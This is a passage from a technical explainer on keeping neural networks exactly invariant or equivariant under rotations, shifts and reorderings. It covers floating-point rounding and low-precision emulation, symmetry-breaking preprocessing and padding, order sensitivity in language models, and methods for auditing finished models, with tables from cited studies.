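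Adding in a fixed order makes results repeatable, but it does not restore permutation invariance. If the program always adds from the first item to the last, shuffling the items still changes the order in which their values are added. Sorting the values before adding them solves this, because every ordering of the same values gives the same sorted list, even when some values are equal. This requires a separate sort for each feature in every sum.

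Another solution is to add integers, because integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits. Suppose all features lie between −8 and 8. The program multiplies each by 65,536, rounds it to an integer, adds up the integers and divides the total by 65,536. Because the program rounds each feature separately before adding, every order gives the same total. Rounding changes each feature by at most 0.000008, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of up to 4,095 features.

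Both methods assume that the program computes an item's features in exactly the same way regardless of its position in the list. They can also fail if even one sum elsewhere in the program has no fixed order. Peltre, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *E3J*, made the message-passing step of a molecular model deterministic, but the predicted forces still varied between runs because other steps added numbers in a varying order.

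### Why rotation is more sensitive to rounding

Rounding acts on each coordinate separately. If a transformation only rearranges coordinates or changes their signs, rounding before or after it gives the same result. In networks built for permutations, whole-pixel shifts or quarter-turns of an image, rounding therefore affects invariance only when the transformation changes the order in which the network adds numbers. Other rotations mix the coordinates, so rounding before the rotation can give a different result from rounding after it. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 30 degrees gives (0.8660, 0.5), which BF16 rounds to (0.8672, 0.5). The original vector needs no rounding and has length 1, but the rounded rotated vector has length 1.001.

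The SO(2) layer, which many recent models of molecules and materials use, shows how this affects a network. It is named after the group of rotations in a plane. For each pair of neighbouring atoms, the layer works as follows:

1. Rotate the features so that the line between the two atoms points along the z-axis.
2. Apply weight matrices that commute with rotations about that axis.
3. Rotate the result back.

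This takes much less computation than a layer that handles all 3D rotations directly. In exact arithmetic, rotating the molecule rotates the output by the same amount. But the rotation also changes the matrices in steps 1 and 3, and it can change the angle of the features about the z-axis in step 2. The computer then multiplies different numbers and rounds them differently, so the output gains an error that depends on the molecule's orientation. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models Through Low-Precision Emulation* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with large language models, whose layers tolerate low precision well.

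### Four formats compared

Lu and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested UMA, which predicts forces between atoms, and MALOQ, which predicts a molecule's Hamiltonian, a matrix that determines its electrons' energies. They rotated each model's input by various angles and compared the output with an exact rotation of the correct result. They recorded the largest difference in any component, without giving its unit, and set a tolerance of 0.0001, ten times stricter than that of e3nn, a common library for equivariant networks. The table's last column covers only MALOQ, on 32 molecular structures kept out of training.

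| Format | Mantissa bits | Largest relative rounding error | Equivariance error | Error in the Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 52 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Not measured | Not measured |
| FP32 | 23 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Below 0.0001 | Baseline |
| TF32 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Just above 0.0001 | 21.6% higher |
| BF16 | 7 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | About 100 times that of TF32 | 2.5 times as high |

TF32 is a mode of NVIDIA's matrix units, which multiply much faster than the GPU's general-purpose FP32 units. Of these native formats, only FP32 met the tolerance. TF32 narrowly missed it but still made the predictions clearly worse, so the tolerance does not seem too strict for this task.

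BF16 rounds 8 times as coarsely as TF32, but its equivariance error was about 100 times as large. The paper does not explain the gap. It may arise because TF32 rounds only the inputs to a matrix product, while BF16 often rounds the stored results as well.

### Emulating higher precision

A program can get a more precise product out of low-precision hardware by splitting each number into pieces. Take 0.3728 × 0.5164 on a machine that can multiply only two-digit whole numbers. The first number splits into 37 hundredths and 28 ten-thousandths, the second into 51 hundredths and 64 ten-thousandths. The three largest products of these pieces give

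37 × 51 / 10⁴ + (37 × 64 + 28 × 51) / 10⁶ = 0.192496.

The exact answer is 0.19251392. Leaving out the smallest product, 28 × 64, saves a quarter of the work and introduces an error of only 0.00002.

Lu and colleagues do the same in base two with 8-bit integers, a method known as the Ozaki scheme. They scale the numbers, then cut each one into slices of 7 bits. The matrix units multiply the slices and add the products exactly in 32-bit integers. FP32 arithmetic then combines the results. Numbers that share a scale also share the position of their last bit, so a number 1,000 times smaller than the largest in its row would keep only 4 of its 14 bits. Lu and colleagues therefore give each block of 128 entries its own scale, which also keeps long sums from overflowing the 32-bit integers.

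With one slice per number, the equivariance error was about as large as with BF16. With two slices it was within the tolerance for both models, and with three it was indistinguishable from the FP32 error. Two slices hold 14 bits, 4 more than TF32's mantissa, and need three integer products. With two slices, the error in MALOQ's predictions was within 0.2% of the FP32 value, training was up to 3.9 times faster than in FP32, and peak memory fell by 58%.

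Other programs split numbers into floating-point pieces. *Accelerating auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with mixed-precision random propagators* (2026) describes a quantum chemistry method that stores each number as two TF32 numbers, which gives a total of about 20 bits. *FastSAR* (2026), on radar imaging, uses two BF16 pieces and three products, which preserves the first 16 significant bits of each number.

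### Lower precision by default

Software can switch to a coarser format without the user's knowledge. JAX, a numerical library from Google, may do this for matrix products even if all inputs and outputs are FP32 arrays. Peltre and colleagues compared several libraries of equivariant operations with an FP64 reference, and most had errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 × 10⁻⁷. The JAX version of e3nn had an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, close to the rounding error of TF32, unless the user set JAX's precision for matrix products to "highest".

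### Effects on molecular simulation

Rounding especially affects quantities that depend on small differences between forces. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, found that using TF32 in finished models made the predicted forces noisy. Relaxing a crystal took more steps, and although the final energies barely changed, errors in thermal conductivity rose sharply.

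The method for computing thermal conductivity helps explain this. The program moves an atom by a small distance h, here 0.035 ångström, and divides the change in force by h to find how stiff the bonds are. It also calculates how the stiffness changes, which requires dividing by h again. With forces in electronvolts per ångström, a random force error of size η becomes an error of roughly 29η in the stiffness and 800η in its rate of change. Increasing h only partly reduced the problem, and switching from FP32 to FP64 did not improve the predictions.

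Kavanagh and colleagues used low precision for most of training and finished at full precision, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Lu and colleagues ran MALOQ's SO(2) layers in BF16 for all of training, and the final loss was 4.8 times as high as with two-slice emulation.

Total energy should stay constant in a simulation that exchanges no heat or work with its surroundings. *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 silicon atoms over 500 picoseconds, or 500,000 steps, running three simulations in each kind of arithmetic, including FP32 emulated with three BF16 products. Energies are in µeV (millionths of an electronvolt).

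| Arithmetic | Average energy drift (µeV per atom per picosecond) | Energy fluctuation (µeV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0115 | 4.28 |
| TF32 | 0.173 | 31.7 |
| Three BF16 products | 0.0270 | 4.14 |

Over 500 picoseconds, the TF32 drift added up to about 86 µeV per atom. If it continued at the same rate for a microsecond, it would reach 0.17 eV per atom, several times the average kinetic energy of an atom at room temperature. The FP32 drift would reach about 0.01 eV. The emulation brought the fluctuation back to the FP32 level, but its drift was still more than twice that of FP32.

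Some simulations also need to compute the same energy every time they evaluate the same arrangement of atoms. A Monte Carlo barostat holds the pressure constant by proposing small changes in volume and accepting or rejecting each one according to the exponential of the energy change. Peltre and colleagues warn that varying summation order would make such simulations "explode". But they also report timings for 100-picosecond runs of this kind with non-deterministic software, so these simulations evidently don't always fail.

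The large constant energies that models add for each atom are another source of error. Near a total of 1,000,000 electronvolts, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.0625 electronvolts apart. The barostat compares energy changes with the thermal energy scale, which is 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature, less than half that spacing. Forces avoid this problem because adding a constant to the energy doesn't change them.

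### When a rounding error becomes a large one

Rounding can change a classifier's prediction only near a decision boundary, since the predicted class can't change if the margin exceeds twice the largest error in any class score. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) placed inputs exactly on the boundary of a simple linear classifier and then moved them away in steps of 10⁻¹². Changing only the order of addition could flip the class up to about 2,400 steps away. In 1,000 ordinary runs on a GPU, no flips occurred at 700 steps or beyond, so repeating a computation many times can miss the worst case.

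Ties cause similar trouble inside a model. If a canonicalization picks out the atom farthest from the centre and two atoms are equally far away, rounding can change which one it picks from one pose to another. An error of 10⁻⁷ then produces a completely different standard pose, which is why LexiCan needs its tolerance. The vector version of ReLU also switches between two formulas, but both give the same output at the switching point, so a rounding error there stays small.

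In long simulations and other repeated predictions, later steps can amplify early errors. One rounding in FP32 can cause a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴. If every step doubled that error, it would be as large as the number itself after 24 steps. This would take 11 steps in TF32 and 53 in FP64, so higher precision delays this but doesn't prevent it.

Errors can also build up more gradually. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) applied a transform used in weather forecasting forwards and backwards 1,000 times to real data on a 25-kilometre grid. An emulation with nine BF16 products remained as accurate as FP32, while one with three TF32 products had larger errors in the wind velocities.

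## Preprocessing and other steps outside the model

An exactly invariant network is usually one part of a longer program. Code before it may resize a photograph or build a graph from a molecule, and code after it turns its output into a decision. The orbit-error theorem has to hold for the whole path from raw input to decision, so one step that breaks the symmetry can void the guarantee.

### The commuting rule

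Let p be the preprocessing and f an invariant network, so that the program computes f(p(x)). Two kinds of preprocessing preserve the guarantee:

- p commutes with the group, so p(gx) = g p(x). Then f(p(gx)) = f(g p(x)) = f(p(x)).
- p removes the transformation, so p(gx) = p(x), as canonicalization does.

In the first case, g may act differently on the preprocessed input than on the raw one, as long as f is also invariant to that action. For example, halving an image's resolution turns a two-pixel shift into a one-pixel shift.

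If p does neither, p(gx) can fall outside the orbit of p(x), and an invariant network can give different outputs on different orbits. Suppose f adds up the brightness of a row of pixels, which makes it exactly invariant to circular shifts, and p keeps the middle four of six pixels:

| | Raw input | After the crop | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Shifted by one | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

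No network placed after the crop can recover the missing 3.

The same rule applies to steps after the network. If the network's output is invariant, the result of any later steps that use only that output is invariant too. When the output is equivariant, like the boxes from an object detector, every later step also has to preserve the symmetry. For example, a filter that discards boxes near the top of the frame breaks it.

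### Resizing, cropping and blank corners

Many programs resize every photograph to a square, even if this distorts it. When a photograph 400 pixels wide and 300 high is resized to 224 by 224, an upright bottle 60 pixels wide and 200 high becomes 34 wide and 149 high. The same bottle lying on its side becomes 112 wide and 45 high, which is not a rotated copy of the upright one. Scaling both sides of the photograph by the same factor and padding the result to a square avoids this.

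Resizing also changes the size of shifts. Going from 256 to 224 pixels turns a one-pixel shift into a shift of 0.875 pixels, which a guarantee for whole-pixel shifts does not cover. The new size helps determine whether a network that subsamples is exact under quarter-turns. Edixhoven and colleagues note that engineers often choose sizes that break this exactness without knowing it, and found that this had made group-convolution networks look worse than other equivariant networks in earlier studies.

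Moving the crop changes the image content, so even the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues lost accuracy when they tested this. ImageNet classifiers usually receive the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. Moving this window by whole pixels needs no interpolation, but it removes a strip of the scene and adds a new one on the opposite side. The original ConvNeXt with its usual zero padding did worst in this test.

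In their test with bilinear interpolation, the researchers added a black border eight pixels wide and moved the image by at most eight pixels, so nothing left the frame and only black pixels could wrap around. They attribute the network's remaining inexactness to the interpolation. A border as wide as the largest expected shift is therefore a good remedy for cropping, if the raw image contains the whole object.

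Rotating a square image by 45 degrees inside its frame cuts off the corners, keeping only 83% of the original content, and leaves four blank triangles from which a network can infer the angle. Quarter-turns have neither problem. For other angles, the program can blank out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, both in training and in use. The circle covers 79% of the frame and rotates onto itself, so this masking commutes with rotation about the centre, apart from interpolation error.

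### How padding reveals position

Padding also happens inside the network. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from beyond the edge, and most convolutional networks use zeros. Those zeros mark the border, so a network can learn to detect where an object is in the frame, even if it pools over all positions at the end and never subsamples.

With zero padding, a network's output can depend on where a pattern appears in the input. Suppose a filter copies each value one place to the right, and the network then takes the maximum over all positions. The row 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, and the maximum is 1. The row 0, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 because the filter moves the 1 out of the row, and the maximum is 0. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to tell whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right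 of an image. The network was always right, even though the patches were identical.

They then compared four ways of handling the image border. The task was to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other, and one of the two test sets swapped these positions.

| Border handling | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions swapped |
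|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks had learned the position of the colours instead of their order. Leaving out the padding does not help, because the filter then covers edge pixels less often than others. Circular padding treats all positions alike, but it places content from one side of the image next to the other side, which Kayhan and van Gemert blame for the lower accuracy. Full convolution adds enough zeros to apply every filter weight to every pixel, so the output is larger than the input and no content is lost at the edges. It made a ResNet-50 15% slower to train.

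The effect reaches far into the image. A ResNet-18 could distinguish the two corners even when the patches were 128 pixels from the nearest edge, and every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge.

Networks also learn position when the task does not require it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained one small layer to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from their features. The rank correlation with the true coordinate was 0.933 for ResNet-152 and 0.742 for VGG16, but only 0.012 when the layer received the photograph itself. On entirely black images, which contain no clue to position, the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.987. Removing zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation to 0.381. The remaining correlation is consistent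 with Kayhan and van Gemert's finding that networks without padding can also use the border.

Later work found the same effect more widely. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives averaging over all positions because the network encodes it in which channels respond. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that the vast majority of models trained with fixed padding probably contain neurons that detect the padding. Fixed padding remains popular because it improves scores when training and test data come from the same source.

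Image generators can depend on padding for the layout of their images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains that a network can locate a pixel near the border from the zeros around it. In *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose attention layers have no position codes. A simple linear layer could predict position from the network's features with an error of 0.006. The error rose to 0.033 when the researchers switched the trained network to circular padding, compared with 0.077 for random features. Images generated with circular, reflected or repeated-edge padding no longer had a sensible layout. Engineers who want translation symmetry therefore need to choose the padding before training.

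When a border is a real physical boundary, the padding can match it. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) uses circular padding on the left and right and zero padding at the top, where the simulated quantities stay close to zero.

### Coordinates, voxels and neighbour lists

A network given absolute coordinates can respond to an object's position, even if only its shape matters. Subtracting the mean position removes translations exactly. Wang's equivariant point-cloud model does this, and its error was the same after large shifts. An unconstrained model given raw coordinates had a median orbit error ratio of 24.8 at the worst combination of rotation and shift. In the worst training run, the ratio was 157.

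Centring can also remove information that a later step needs. Wang's planner had to move objects to a target position, which the centred encoding does not contain, so Wang passed the mean position to the planner separately. In the experiment where two objects turned each other, centring each object separately removed the direction from one to the other. The equivariant model's error was 0.46 without that direction and 0.30 with it as an input.

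A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and records which of them contain points. Suppose the cubes are one unit wide and two points lie at 0.4 and 0.6 along one axis. They share a cube, but after a shift of 0.5 they lie at 0.9 and 1.1, in different cubes. Voxelization commutes only with whole-cube shifts and with the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself. A network that works on the points directly avoids this problem. If the grid is required, centring the point cloud first removes the effect of translations, and averaging over the 24 rotations makes the program exactly invariant to those rotations but not to others.

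Graph networks for molecules usually connect each atom to all atoms within a cutoff distance. Rotation preserves distances, so it doesn't change these connections. However, programs often limit the number of neighbours to save memory. In a simple cubic crystal, every atom has six nearest neighbours at the same distance, so a limit of four drops two of them. The choice can depend on the order of the atoms in the file or on rounding, so reordering or rotating the crystal can change the graph. Setting the limit above the largest number of neighbours that occurs prevents this.

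### Sets and graphs as text

A language model receives a set or graph as a sequence of tokens, so the program has to list the items in some order, even though that order has no meaning. The model's position encodings and causal mask both depend on this order. The encodings mark each token's place in the sequence, and the mask lets each token use information only from earlier ones.

Reordering even a very short list can change a model's answer. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East". The model answered correctly, but answered wrongly when Clubs and Spades were swapped. Reordering the set changed the answer to a few percent of the questions in the study.

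Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (*Lost in Serialization*, 2025) ran language models more than 1.5 million times on 49 graph problems, varying the node numbers, the order of the edges and the text format. One problem asks for a maximum matching in a graph whose nodes fall into two groups. In the benchmark, the first group always had the lowest numbers. Models fine-tuned on such data could learn to rely on this numbering, and their accuracy dropped when the researchers renumbered the nodes.

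Fine-tuning generally made answers vary less under renumbering, but mainly because more of them were correct. It also made the models more sensitive to edge order and format. Sorting the edges removes the effect of their order but not the effect of node numbering. Larger models were more robust, and the largest, gpt-oss-120B, was 88% accurate in three of the four text formats.

Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, measured the effect of node order alone. Each node held a passage of text with an access code and a reference to another node, and the model had to follow a chain of references and return the code at the end. Vajda fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and tested it on the same graphs with their nodes in different orders. With 128 nodes and two references to follow, accuracy was 94.0% when the nodes on the path came first and in path order, and 37.3% when they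 were in reverse order about three quarters of the way through the text.

Vajda's remedy changes the model in three ways:

1. Position numbers restart at zero in each node, so they no longer depend on where the node appears in the text.
2. Tokens in the graph can use information from all other tokens in the graph, before or after them. The causal mask applies only to the answer.
3. The graph's connections enter as adjustments to the attention between pairs of nodes, which do not depend on the order of the nodes.

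The modified model had 100% accuracy on the two-reference task in every order. Across all the tests, reordering left its prediction unchanged in 11,997 of 12,000 cases, and Vajda attributes the other three to the order of floating-point addition. A training step took about twice as long as for a standard language model. The invariance guarantee covers the order of the nodes but not their names, because the names are part of the text.

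These studies tested open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, so they do not show how sensitive the strongest current models are.

### A planner that breaks the symmetry

In robot control, the last step is often a planner, which uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Wang proves that if the model, the planner and the world all have the symmetry, rotating the task rotates the robot's entire path and leaves the final error unchanged.

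Wang tested this on the simulated block-pushing task. The planner generates random action sequences, predicts their results with the model, and searches again near the best ones. Wang ran 48 tasks in a familiar orientation, repeated them in unfamiliar ones with the same random seeds, and compared the final errors in the block's angle.

The symmetric planner limits the length of each action, so the allowed actions form a disk. It also searches equally in all directions, and Wang rotated its random numbers along with the task. The original planner limits the two components of each action separately, so the allowed actions form a square. Actions can have length 1.41 along the square's diagonals but only 1 along the axes, so the square is symmetric under quarter-turns but not under other rotations. The original planner also adjusts its search range separately for each component.

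| Planner | Equivariant model, average change in error | Equivariant model, largest change in one task | Unconstrained model, average change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, disk limit | 0.00° | 0.00005° | +3.68° |
| Original, box limit | −0.71° | 34° | +3.74° |

The equivariant model was equally exact in both rows, so the changes of up to 34 degrees came from the planner. They went in both directions, and their average was not distinguishable from zero. The planner therefore broke the guarantee for individual tasks without making unfamiliar orientations detectably harder on average. The near-zero changes with the symmetric planner also depend on rotating the random numbers, which is possible only in an experiment. In practice, a symmetric planner would give the same distribution of errors at every orientation, but individual runs would differ.

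If a robot's motors impose the box, rather than the software, the physical task lacks the full symmetry, so changing the planner cannot restore it.

Canonicalization can be applied without replacing an existing planner. Wang rotated each task to a standard frame based on the goal angle, ran the original planner there and rotated the chosen action back. Over 48 tasks, the average change in error was 0.64 degrees with this step and 0.15 degrees without it. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and the test was too noisy to show any benefit.

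In a 3D version of the experiment, individual errors changed by up to 25 degrees with the original planner and still by up to 3.8 degrees with a symmetric one. The model's equivariance error was only about 10⁻⁶, but that was occasionally enough to change which of two nearly equal plans the symmetric planner kept.

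## Testing a finished model

Engineers need to test the finished model because a proof of invariance covers only the design, and one wrong image size or software setting can stop the model they run from being exactly invariant. Most of the test needs no labels, because it compares the model's output for an input with its output for a transformed copy.

### The audit, step by step

1. Choose the transformations, including some that the architecture does not treat specially. Leave out the identity.
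2. Apply them to the raw inputs, before any resizing, cropping or centring.
3. Run the whole program on the original and transformed inputs, with the number format and settings it will have in use.
4. Compute the relative equivariance error for every input and transformation.
5. If there are labels, compute the accuracy separately for each transformation. Also compute the worst-case accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the program gets every transformed copy right.
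6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on inputs unlike the training data.

The relative equivariance error is

E(x, g) = ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f is the whole program and ρ(g) is the group's action on the output. Dividing by the size of the output allows comparisons between models. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) shows for linear layers that rescaling the weights or the input leaves an error of this kind unchanged.

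Relative error can hide a failure when the output contains a large constant. If an output is 1,000 plus a varying part of about 1, and a rotation changes the varying part by 0.5, the relative error is only 0.0005. For quantities such as energies, it is better to report the absolute error in physical units.

The identity always gives an error of zero, so *REViT* excludes it from the average. With quarter-turns, including it would lower the average error by a quarter. The choice of the other transformations also matters, because a model that averages over eight turns is exactly invariant to those eight, and testing only those would miss its errors at the angles in between. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) cautions that testing a finite set of transformations gives evidence only about those transformations, not about the continuous group that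 contains them.

### Why averages hide failures

A classifier with 90% accuracy at each of ten angles has an average accuracy of 90%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly at all ten angles, can range from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the classifier fails on the same 10% of images at every angle, and 0% if it misclassifies each image at exactly one angle.

Average error can also be a poor guide to equivariance. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (Patel, 2026) trained networks to predict how the velocity of a simulated fluid changes at scattered points. The last column gives the largest increase in forecast error over 1,000 random rotations, relative to the error in the original orientation.

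| Network | Forecast error, original | Forecast error, rotated | Equivariance error | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.01145 | 0.01153 | 0.163 | 1.41% |
| Unconstrained, trained on rotated copies | 0.01152 | 0.01151 | 0.090 | 0.27% |
| Built-in symmetry | 0.01149 | 0.01149 | 0.00000006 | 0.00004% |

The forecast errors are nearly equal, but the equivariance errors differ by a factor of more than a million. This is partly because the fluid barely changes in one step. Predicting no change gives a forecast error of 0.0122, so even a large inconsistency in the predicted change has little effect on the forecast. Patel's equivariance error measures the predicted change alone. It divides by the combined size of the two predictions it compares, so it is about half of E.

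Patel reports the mean, the 95th percentile and the largest value found, and notes that the true maximum may be higher. If 1% of rotations cause a failure, a test of eight random rotations finds no failures 92% of the time, and a test of 300 finds none 5% of the time. If only one rotation in 1,000 causes a failure, even a test of 1,000 finds none 37% of the time.

A targeted search can do better than random sampling, depending on the method. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) looked for camera rotations that made an aircraft's vision system fail. A gradient-based search got stuck and did no better than random sampling, while a global search found the most damaging rotations in every range tested. For rotations in a plane, an engineer can test every half degree instead.

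Results for each angle can also point to the cause of a model's errors. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested robot controllers at eight angles, and one version had higher errors at the angles halfway between quarter-turns. This pattern suggests that some part of the controller handles only quarter-turns well.

### Inputs and weights that training did not produce

Learned symmetry can weaken on unfamiliar data. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver and colleagues found that both convolutional networks and vision transformers trained to classify images had a larger equivariance error on test images than on training images, and the largest on medical images of tissue and retinas.

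An exactly equivariant model should pass an equivariance test on any valid input, including random noise, and with any weights. Engineers can therefore test the architecture before training it. *REViT-v2* (2026) tested a randomly initialised network on 1,024 ImageNet images, so that training could not affect the result.

The usual starting weights can hide mistakes, though. Many networks start with all biases at zero, so a bias that breaks rotation equivariance has no effect until training changes it. Patel's network starts with its last layer at zero and predicts no change for any input, so before training it would pass the test even if its other layers were wrong. Giving every weight and bias a random nonzero value avoids both problems.

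### Finding the cause of an error

Repeating the test in FP64 shows whether rounding causes the error. An ordinary rounding error is about 500 million times smaller in FP64 than in FP32, so an error that stays the same has another cause. The inputs, weights and rotation matrices must all be in FP64, because a rotation matrix computed in FP32 introduces its own error.

The next test uses only transformations that map the grid onto itself, such as quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts. If the error disappears, the cause is probably interpolation or aliasing. A model that passes this test may still fail on other transformations. Gruver and colleagues point out that whole-pixel shifts don't reveal the aliasing caused by nonlinearities.

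If an error remains, the engineer can test each layer alone. Let h be the input that layer φ receives when the program processes x. The layer's own error is the difference between φ(gh) and gφ(h). Earlier layers cannot contribute to this error, because φ receives an exactly transformed input. Comparing the features after each layer in full runs on x and gx gives the accumulated error instead.

Removing suspect layers can also show where the error comes from. In *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, Mulder, Price and colleagues (2026) built networks for fields on a sphere, such as wind. The convolutional layers had errors of about 10⁻¹⁵, and whole networks were equivariant up to rounding once the researchers removed the activations and normalization. The error in the full networks must therefore come from those two kinds of layer.

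### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a clothing classifier has the same layers as the small digit network that is exact under quarter-turns at 28 pixels but not at 29. By mistake, the preprocessing resizes every image to 29 pixels. The audit gives:

| Turn | Accuracy | Relative error, FP32 | Relative error, FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 91% | 0 | 0 |
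| 90° | 88% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 180° | 86% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 270° | 88% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The average accuracy is 88%, which looks acceptable. The worst-case accuracy is 80%, so one image in five fails in at least one orientation. The error is the same in FP64, so rounding is not the cause, and quarter-turns need no interpolation. The engineer then tests each step separately in FP64:

| Step | Own relative error |
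|---|---|
| Resizing to 29 pixels | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Convolutions 1 and 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Max pooling | 0.12 |
| Convolutions 3 to 7 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The pooling layer receives a map 25 pixels wide, which fails the size condition for quarter-turns. Resizing causes this failure, although it does not itself break the symmetry. The engineer changes the size to 28 pixels, retrains the network and repeats the audit. The relative error should now be around 10⁻⁷ in FP32 and 10⁻¹⁶ in FP64, and the worst-case accuracy should equal the accuracy at every rotation.

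### The Lie derivative

Layer tests normally compare an input with a copy that has undergone a sizeable transformation. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues proposed measuring the effect of an extremely small one. Let g_t be a rotation by the angle t. The Lie derivative of a model f at the input x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

Computing Lf(x) involves rotating the input x slightly, running the model f, rotating the output back, and dividing the change in the output by the angle. The local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over test inputs.

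For an invariant output, ρ does nothing, and adding up the small changes gives the effect of a large rotation:

f(g_t x) − f(x) = integral of Lf(g_s x) from s = 0 to t.

If Lf is zero at every angle along the way, the output never changes. A zero at one angle doesn't rule out changes at others. The method also cannot test reflections or permutations, because a series of tiny steps cannot produce them.

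For two layers, the chain rule gives

L(φ₂ ∘ φ₁)(x) = (Lφ₂)(φ₁(x)) + J₂ (Lφ₁)(x),

where the matrix J₂ describes how the second layer changes a small difference in its input. This makes it possible to calculate how much each layer contributes to the final error.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in equivariance. Some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, despite having less symmetry built in. Much of the error in the convolutional networks came from subsampling and nonlinearities, while the largest single source in the transformers was cutting the image into patches. Zhang's blurring reduced the error, but better training methods, larger models and more data reduced it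 further.

These were ordinary convolutional networks with aliasing, so the result is not evidence against exactly invariant ones. It also concerned small transformations of mostly familiar images.

*SEIS* (2026) found that convolutional networks become less equivariant and more invariant with depth, while models that process images as patches follow different patterns. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses equivariance error as a percentage of the loss. Like Hoyos and colleagues, it uses the same kind of spread between predictions after they are rotated back. If the average squared error is 0.50 and the spread contributes 0.05, equivariance error makes up 10% of the loss.

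### When the assumed action is wrong

To compute the Lie derivative of a hidden layer, the tester has to know how the layer's features should transform. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) showed what happens if the tester assumes the wrong transformation. They compared four point-cloud networks using the Lie derivative divided by the size of the features, assuming that the features don't change under rotation. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score.

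| Network | Relative Lie derivative | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.000000 |
| Unconstrained, trained on rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.008651 |
| Unconstrained, no rotated copies | 0.6413 | 0.042468 |
| Unconstrained, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460116 |

A lower Lie derivative should mean better equivariance, but the exact network has the highest value and the untrained network has the lowest. A vector that turns with the input changes at a rate equal to its own length, so the relative error is 1 if the vector isn't turned back, which matches the exact network's score. The untrained network scores well because its features hardly respond to the input.

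CKA can be calculated without specifying how the features should transform. It takes the features of a set of examples, subtracts their mean, and calculates the inner products between them. It does this for the original and the transformed examples, then compares the two tables of inner products. If the transformation rotates or reflects all the feature vectors in the same way, the inner products stay the same and CKA is 1. A score below 1 therefore rules out this kind of equivariance, but a score of 1 does not prove that the features transform correctly, because rotating them all by the same wrong angle also gives 1.

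### Aliasing that CKA misses

Schlesinger and colleagues also found that CKA barely responds to aliasing. They rotated 256 handwritten digits by 114.6 degrees and examined the feature map of a rotation-equivariant network in three forms. They knew how these features should transform, so they could compute the true equivariance error.

| Feature map | Relative equivariance error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
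| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Subsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then subsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Subsampling raised the equivariance error by 62%, and blurring first removed most of the increase. CKA stayed near 0.999 throughout, and its tiny changes went in the wrong direction. Randomly mismatching the examples lowered CKA to between 0.04 and 0.07, so the score is not high for all data. According to the paper, CKA barely changed because interpolation alters every feature slightly but leaves the similarities between examples almost intact.

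CKA is useful for studying hidden layers whose transformation rule is unknown. An audit of a finished model should use the equivariance error, because we know how the final output should change when the input is transformed.

### Grading 64 potentials without reference data

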